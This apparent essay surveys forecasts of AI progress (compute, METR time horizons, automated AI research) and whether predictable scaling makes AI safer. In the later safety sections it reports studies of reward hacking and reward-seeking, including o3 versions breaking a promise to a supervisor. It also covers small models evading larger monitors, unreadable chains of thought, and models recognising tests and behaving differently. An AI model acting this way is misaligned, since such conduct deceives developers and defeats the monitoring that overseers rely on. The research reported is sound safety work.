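Text is the input closest to running out. At the 2022 ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^29 FLOP would train a model of 29 trillion parameters on about 580 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that people have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text, much of it presumably not worth training on. The Stanford panel thinks a shortage of good new data is already limiting scaling, and expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Epoch AI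 thinks images, video and AI-written text can fill the gap. RL needs much less human writing. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and generated trillions of tokens of attempts.

Epoch AI sees none of these limits clearly ending the trend before 2030, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports this view. But the limits on money and chips both tighten at about the end of the decade, so extending fivefold growth much beyond then would be a mistake.

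### Extending the trend in abilities

A forecaster can avoid the uncertain step from compute to ability by extrapolating ability itself. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve that shows its chance of success falling as tasks take people longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is defined the same way and is much shorter.

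In its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every 196 days since the record began in 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year and the second by 6.9. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Extrapolating from that figure to the end of 2026 gives 20 hours on the slower trend and 41 on the faster one.

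*I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast that the METR time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, when even the faster trend would have given about 7. The paper treats the 12-hour figure as imprecise, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

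Since then, models have become too capable for the test to measure fully. Metavert notes in October 2026 that METR had last updated its published horizons in May. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability, though it judged the advance to be roughly on trend. The trend is of little use to forecasters if they can no longer add new measurements to it.

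Doublings of the time horizon are also not equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data from 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this range in roughly 2023 and 2024, which could explain part of the apparent acceleration in those years, but not why horizons kept doubling quickly once they were several hours long.

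The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more subjects and is not yet saturated. Growth in its scores rose from 6 points a year to 14 in 2024, and there are signs of another acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous year and a half. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

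Whether a line on such a chart is straight depends on the scale, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a proper scale. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody knows whether ten points on an index are the same amount of improvement at the top as at the bottom. This undermines claims that ability is growing "exponentially" more than it undermines forecasts of the index itself. It also means that a forecast score has to be translated into something people care about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

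### Who underestimated progress, and by how much

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised a result in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

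| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
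| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd, who had been more bullish than most of the panel on both benchmarks, gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a problem in the class of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. Revenue has exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive. Overall, however, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it predicted. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on the wider economy's output or employment by now.

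Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged S-curves. Near the bottom of the curve, going from 2 percent to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a score can still be low after a lot of progress.

Knowing this doesn't make the forecast easy, as FrontierMath shows. The best score at the start of 2025 was 2 percent, or 24 percent counting OpenAI's newly announced o3. By the end of the year it was about 41 percent. Extending the rise in log-odds by nine months gives a forecast for September 2026 of about 90 percent if the trend starts at 2 percent, and about 55 percent if it starts at 24. The first forecast would have been nearly perfect and the second much too low, but the method doesn't determine which starting point to use.

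Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey from the start of 2025. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60 percent and the actual score was 73 percent. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was 62 percent and models scored 82 percent. These forecasts covered only one year, and most were for tests on which models had already begun to make progress.

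The errors seem to come mainly from predicting abilities from inputs. An older analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of compute. *AI in 2030* fits the same pattern. Its trend in training compute still holds, but it predicted that models would solve FrontierMath in 2027 at the earliest. It also used proving a substantial new theorem to illustrate a complete lack of progress, but AI systems had proved many such theorems within 13 months.

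### AI that does AI research

Input-based forecasts usually assume that people improve AI methods at a slowly changing rate. *AI in 2030* notes that progress could exceed its projections if AI research is automated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, is the closest look at whether this has begun. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

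If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.8-fold. The estimate is uncertain, because it rests partly on judgement and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A small experiment gives some independent support. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The two figures match by coincidence, since the experiment compares two models on one task and the assessment covers a whole company. But the experiment assigned models at random, so it is good evidence that a better model can save researchers a lot of time.

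A one-off doubling would only bring forecasts forward. The larger question is whether faster research produces better AI that speeds up research again, and so on without any more chips, which people call a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models the answer depends on one number:

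r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs).

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, each takes longer.

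Current growth rates put r above or below the threshold, depending on how fast efficiency is improving. If research inputs grow as fast as Anthropic's compute, they grow about sixfold a year, because spending rises fourfold and chips improve 1.49-fold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, r is log 3 / log 6, or 0.61, and each doubling takes about 50% longer than the one before. If it improves tenfold, r is 1.29, and each doubling takes about 14% less time. The calculation is crude, because research also needs people, whose numbers grow more slowly than chips. But it shows how much the dispute depends on the rate of efficiency gains, which is poorly measured.

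Methods that save more compute at larger scales make estimates of r too high. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. Someone who measures the saving after years of growth in compute records the factor of 4, but compute would stay nearly fixed during a software explosion, so the gain would be much smaller.

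Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months or a year earlier. In another made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would have to train a model with the 2026 methods on 2025's 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

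This is a good argument that scale dependence doesn't settle the matter, but the correction isn't negligible. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the logarithm of the gain, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An r of 1.29 would become 0.98, so how much the correction matters depends on how far r starts from 1.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns diminish sharply, and that companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace of progress. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

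METR's assessment, published five weeks later, weakens the last of these points but doesn't refute it, because AI assistance can double the pace of research once without producing enough further improvement to double it again. Naam admits that he may be underestimating AI, as many people have before. His argument about resources is the strongest part of the case, because AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would limit how many ideas they could test. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

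The next few generations of models should help show which of these views is right. If Naam is right, Anthropic's pace will settle at a new level. If r is above 1, the pace will keep rising as AI takes over more of the work, even if compute growth doesn't speed up. For a more direct test, Davidson wants companies to publish how well their new methods perform at the previous year's scale. Outsiders could then calculate r instead of guessing it.

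## Whether predictable progress makes AI safer

Predictable progress might make AI safer because a steady trend gives people time to prepare. But companies can use the same trend to learn how to build more capable systems, whether or not anyone understands how those systems work. Both arguments rely on the same scaling curves, and each depends on several premises, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

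### The case for optimism

The optimistic argument has three premises: people can foresee the inputs to AI, they can predict from those inputs which dangerous abilities are coming, and they will act on the warning. If all three hold, a hospital could secure its computers a year before models learn to break into them.

The inputs to AI progress are fairly easy to foresee. Training compute has grown at a steady rate for years, and data centres take so long to build that outsiders can see them coming. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that scaling laws turn model-building from trial and error into something closer to engineering, because developers can calculate in advance how much compute they need to reach a given loss. Since then, compute has become a weaker signal of progress. The largest training run no longer shows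 which company is ahead, and outsiders can't see a better training method being developed the way they can see a data centre being built.

It is much harder to predict which dangerous abilities the inputs will bring. Ganguli and colleagues compare the problem to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a single day. Researchers still dispute how suddenly new abilities appear, but Ganguli and colleagues also give a reason new abilities could surprise people even if they develop gradually. People can ask a language model to do anything, so nobody learns that it has an ability until someone thinks to try it. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, soon found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any subject.

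To show how a harmful ability can appear unnoticed, the team asked language models to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime. The models weren't built for this task, and the team argues against using them for it. Accuracy and racial bias both grew with model size, and a loss curve would not have revealed either. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, got 63 percent of cases right, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program made for the purpose. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the largest model wrongly flagged Black people 2.21 times as often as white people when the prompt mentioned race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

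So the inputs mainly help us anticipate dangers that we already have tests for. Hacking is one of these, but even so, forecasters at the start of 2025 underestimated how much models would improve at it that year.

Whether people use the warning that predictable progress gives them depends partly on who they are. Ganguli and colleagues worried that smooth scaling laws "de-risk" investment. Most research projects need an open-ended amount of money for an uncertain return, but a scaling law lets a company estimate both the cost and the general improvement it will get. They therefore expected companies to build and release large models quickly despite not knowing what the models could do. Early evidence fitted this. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States began announcing models of similar size in quick succession.

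Something similar may have happened with METR's time-horizon graph. METR measures AI abilities largely to help people manage the risks, and its *november 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to feed its work directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. But the forum post *measuring is not enough anymore* quotes two partners at Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, who wrote in January 2026, citing the graph, that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. The post infers that the graph has probably drawn more venture funding into AI. Nobody has measured how much, and some of that money would surely have come anyway.

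Other people do respond with caution. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki argues that, given the expected pace of progress, defenders have only a narrow window to secure critical computer systems with the best available models. He also says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. People therefore do use the warning, as the argument assumes, but for opposite purposes, and a forecast can't determine which use will prevail.

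### The case for concern

The pessimistic argument also has three premises: developers can pay for more capable models without understanding their abilities, a known method for improving models encourages rivals to race, and the inputs that make models more capable do not make them safer.

Few people dispute that AI models are poorly understood. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", because it is made by repeating one simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of compute. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, but nobody can fully describe how the whole model behaves. He says there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which would predict how a model trained in some situations will act in others. He doubts that people will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Current methods also improve abilities faster when they are easy to measure.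 This is a problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people would want, because nobody has a good way to measure alignment.

One reply is that understanding can come afterwards, from studying the finished models. Olah told 80,000 Hours that theorising about safety in advance can easily lead researchers astray, and that he would rather examine real systems to learn how they might be unsafe. Ganguli, Olah and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that many of the most surprising abilities appear only at large scale, and that the harms of a small model may differ from those of a large one. A safety researcher who can use only small models might therefore work on the wrong problems.

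Olah also thinks the work would be worth doing even if it only partly succeeded. Researchers who can't understand a whole model might still be able to tell whether it is being manipulative. Failing that, they might catch dangerous models some of the time and get another chance to train a safe one. Suppose a check catches three dangerous models in ten. Relying on it for any one model would be reckless, but if it caught problems increasingly often over several generations, that would suggest dangerous models were becoming more common.

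Researchers can't study the largest models until somebody builds them. Pachocki reports that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences, was key to making the early AI assistants, and developers could monitor models' written reasoning only after they had built reasoning models. This supports Olah's view that safety researchers need access to the most capable systems. It is a weaker argument for building still larger ones, since researchers understand only small parts of the models they already have.

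The record also clearly shows a race. According to Pachocki, OpenAI saw consistent returns to scale in several projects around 2017 and then sought far more compute than it had planned to use, believing this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what happened there. He now gives the same reason for working towards AI that improves itself, though he says he doesn't think greatly accelerating the research is the right collective choice. A company that reasons this way will keep going even if its leaders would prefer everyone to slow down.

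The cost of scaling does limit the number of competitors. Ganguli and colleagues recall that a graduate student trained AlexNet on one desktop computer for a few thousand dollars, while GPT-3 cost several million. A frontier run now costs far more, and a handful of rich companies could probably reach an agreement more easily than hundreds of university groups. But this limit is temporary, because the compute needed to match any existing model falls quickly. Pachocki says the strongest argument he knows for moving fast is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect themselves against other AI. That is a serious argument, though it rests largely on the assumption that rivals won't stop.

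Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. This would be less worrying if models became safer as they became more capable, and researchers have tried to measure directly whether they do.

### A scaling law for a safety problem

In the 2021 interview, Olah said he would find scaling laws for safety really exciting. Whether a model is aligned might depend smoothly on its size and on how much training signal it gets for doing what people want. If so, researchers could measure existing models and predict how safe a larger one would be before anyone built it. Safety research, which in Olah's view is always "playing catch-up", could then get ahead.

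The closest thing to such a law concerns a side effect of training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to score highly with the reward model. But the reward model makes mistakes, so beyond some point the language model gets better scores by exploiting them while its answers get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

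Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to judge 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these judgements to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one, which they called the gold standard.

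The horizontal axis of their law is the distance d that optimisation has moved the language model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The team studied RL and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gold-standard score R followed

R = d(α − β × d) for best-of-n, and

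R = d(α − β × ln d) for RL.

In both formulas, α represents the benefit of optimising and β the damage from exploiting the reward model's errors. For best-of-n, the distance depends only on n, since the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. In a hypothetical example, α = 1 for two reward models, a poor one with β = 0.25 and a better one with β = 0.15.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score, poor reward model | True score, better reward model |
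|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.63 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

With the poor reward model, choosing among about 150 answers gives the best result, and choosing among 60,000 gives a worse result than choosing among ten. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), so a lower β lets the developer optimise harder before the answers get worse.

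In the experiments, the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so it is possible to predict the peak for a reward model of a given size. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Making the language model larger did not make the problem worse. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at about the same distance, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was almost the same.

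This comes close to what Olah hoped for, at least for one problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits newer methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. There is also no clean law for the amount of preference data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. Gao and colleagues found only that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that more data helped after that.

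The larger limitation is that the experiment treated its gold standard as infallible. Real people contradict themselves and sometimes prefer a persuasive falsehood to a dull truth. The law describes how far a reward model departs from the judge it was trained to imitate, but not how far that judge departs from what people would want if they knew all the facts.

### What improves as models grow

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general ability and training compute. Taken at face value, this contradicts the premise that safety doesn't improve with the same inputs as ability.

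Whether higher benchmark scores mean safer AI depends on what the benchmarks measure. Suppose a truthfulness test requires a model to pick the true statement out of four. A model that knows more will score higher, even if it is no more inclined to tell the truth when a lie would serve its task better. This knowledge is still useful for safety, because a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes harms fewer patients. Scale should therefore reduce the harm that comes from incompetence. But a high score on such a test is little evidence of whether a highly capable model would deliberately do something its developers don't want.

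The paper's title refers to passing off a gain in ability as a gain in safety. The paper proposes that safety research should concentrate on properties that researchers can separate from general ability, which a developer won't get just by training a bigger model.

Some harms grow smoothly with scale instead. Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of models' text, meaning how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable it was, rose steadily with model size, and another team found much the same in similar models. A model that is better at predicting human writing is presumably also better at predicting its nastier parts. The trend was predictable, so someone could have planned for it, but larger models were still more toxic.

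### Accidents or wrong goals

A capable model could be dangerous because it consistently pursues the wrong goal or because it behaves erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure becomes more common with scale. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors using a standard formula from statistics,

error = bias² + variance.

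A model has high bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if it picks a different wrong answer each time. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when none is.

The clearest result was that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much more incoherent, though about as accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but one of them. Length itself may therefore matter less than whatever makes a model ramble on a particular attempt.

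Size had mixed effects on coherence. In the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained small transformers to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger transformers got closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

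Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, its incoherence is 40 percent. A larger model with 0.06 and 0.09 has an incoherence of 60 percent, though its total error is 0.15 rather than 0.50. The team confirmed that averaging several attempts reduces variance, but nobody can average several attempts at an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a company's records.

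Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would be good news for anyone worried about AI systems that scheme to take power. But the evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin, because most of it comes from tasks with a known right answer, where the objective was clear. They also warn that consistent errors could come to dominate as models become more capable if developers train them on a badly specified objective, and RL against an imperfect grader creates that risk.

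### Reward-seeking in one training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether RL teaches models to please the grader instead of doing what their developers intend. The two motives are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. If each copy then leans more than the other towards what its documents implied the grader rewards, the model is at least partly seeking reward.

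The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had made its supervisor a promise that it then had to break to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
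| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to how often the later version broke its promise without any documents, so the invented documents didn't make an honest model dishonest. The later version became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on the reward it expected.

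A second set of tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during the run. Their tendency to side with one authority over another changed little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so it is unlikely that RL had just made the model more responsive to instructions generally. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the results come from a single run.

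Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies do more RL, because working out what the grader wants helps in many different tasks.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, puts this idea in mathematical form, with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

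A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model can earn reward in each environment either with a trick that works only there or by reasoning about the grader, which works everywhere. Each trick starts with a weight of 1, and reasoning about the grader starts with a weight of 0.001. Each round of training takes place in one environment and multiplies the weight of both strategies that work there by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds, reasoning about the grader has a weight of 21. If the rounds were split evenly between two environments, each trick was reinforced 500 times and has a weight of 145, so it still outweighs reasoning about the grader. If they were split among ten, each trick was reinforced only 100 times and has a weight of 2.7, so reasoning about the grader outweighs it.

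The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with its own toy model. Enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start, and the threshold for this is almost a straight line on a log-log plot. This is a scaling law for a safety problem, though so far only in a toy model. It is worrying because developers vary their training to make models more generally capable. The same reasoning should favour any good trait that earns reward everywhere in training, so the outcome depends on what graders reward.

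In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find that RL increased reward-seeking. Olmo's RL may have been too limited to produce the effect, or o3 may be unusual. Højmark and colleagues' result is good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking, but one run and one failed replication don't establish how often it does.

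### Reading a model's reasoning

Models write down their reasoning, so developers can sometimes catch one seeking reward. OpenAI has tried not to train on the content of this chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide its reasoning. Pachocki says that monitoring the chain of thought is OpenAI's main bet for checking how alignment generalises, but that the company can rely on it less and less.

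One of the causes he gives follows directly from scaling. As pretraining improves, models can do more without writing any reasoning, so monitoring what they write reveals less of what produces their behaviour. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they mix it with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers do have to supervise those messages.

RL can make a model's chain of thought harder to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies why chains of thought fill up with strange or apparently meaningless language. It proves that RL on checkable tasks puts no limit on this drift, while training on example answers does. In experiments, the drift appeared when RL taught a kind of reasoning that the base model could not already produce. Koller also proves that developers can't restrict the drift without restricting the expected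 reward. If these results hold, keeping reasoning readable will reduce performance most where RL adds the most new ability.

Nobody yet has a scaling law for how well monitoring works overall. METR aims to establish scaling laws for automated monitors, and its early results are mixed. *Early Results on Monitorability in QA Settings* (Cheng, Kwa and Parikh, 2025) found that monitors detect a hidden side task more easily when the task is harder, which is encouraging because the most dangerous tasks are probably hard. It also found that small models can learn to evade larger monitors, so a developer can't ensure safety just by making the monitor larger than the model it watches.

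### When models recognise a test

All these trends depend on tests, which models increasingly recognise. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Newer models were better at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

If models behave differently when they suspect a test, measured misbehaviour can show a false trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 1 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 20 percent of the time, the measured rate is 8.2 percent. If the next model suspects a test 90 percent of the time and is otherwise identical, the measured rate is 1.9 percent. Measured misbehaviour would fall by more than three quarters, although behaviour in real use had not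 changed. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour if a model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is at stake.

Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that when its researchers search for scenarios that make a model fail, they often fit the details to the models they are working with. A newer model may then seem safer only because nobody has yet found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

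Reward-seeking makes the problem worse, because a model that optimises for graders' approval will do well on alignment tests for that reason. Højmark and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 identify a choice between a grader's wishes and a user's as a test and then choose the user's, an answer that looks like good alignment when taken alone.

For this reason there is no reliable trend for how models behave when they believe nobody is checking, or for how far good values carry over to unfamiliar situations. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits OpenAI's long-running alignment research. That is evidence that directed work can help, but comparing two models doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

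Højmark and colleagues' method avoids part of the difficulty because it trains beliefs into a model instead of stating them in a prompt that the model might recognise as a test. Researchers could apply it to successive models from several companies to build the kind of series Olah wanted. They would need access to versions saved during training, and only the developers can give that access for the leading models.

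## Compute and loss as points of control

Regulators who can't fully trust tests of how a model behaves can still look at what went into it. If a few measurable inputs drive most of the progress in AI, lawmakers can use them to identify the models that need the most care, as several laws already do with training compute. Companies can also use them to agree on where to stop. Pachocki proposed this in November 2026, with limits based partly on loss.

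### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Chips are physical goods that a supplier can decline to sell, while withholding data or algorithms requires stopping people from copying files. Regulators can also count chips, and can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips used, their speed and how long they ran. Very few firms supply AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

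Large training runs are also hard to hide, because a company can't buy the equipment and electricity they need without its suppliers knowing. An H100 chip working at 40 percent of full speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips for three months. If each chip and its share of the cooling uses 1.4 kilowatts, the site draws about 45 megawatts.

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these facts to learn who can train the largest models, to steer compute towards projects they favour, and to deny it to developers who break the rules. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. All of this depends on compute mattering a great deal. If a clever team could reach the frontier with a hundredth of the usual chips, restricting chips would give governments much less control.

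### The risk of concentrating power

The same facts worry people who fear powerful companies and governments more than they fear the models. If compute is scarce, countable and easy to withhold, whoever allocates it also decides who can build advanced AI. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in the 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build them. He warned that those organisations could abuse that power, and that everyone else would be less able to study the technology or defend against it.

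Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, protecting chip users' privacy, and reviewing the controls regularly. These safeguards help ordinary users more than they help a would-be competitor to the largest companies, because that competitor needs compute on the scale the controls cover.

One reply is that compute is already concentrated. Few organisations can pay for 32,000 chips, whatever the law says, and universities have not gained a place at the frontier in an unregulated market. Rules that ration chips or license training do give power to whoever administers them, but a rule that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans takes a little power away from those developers. The objection is therefore much stronger against control over who may have compute than against duties for those who have the most, and legislators have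 so far mostly imposed duties.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and also take the developer's revenue into account.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
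| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days; above the revenue line, also publish a safety framework | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

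Under all of these laws, developers can still train larger models, but they must meet certain requirements or be fined. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation.

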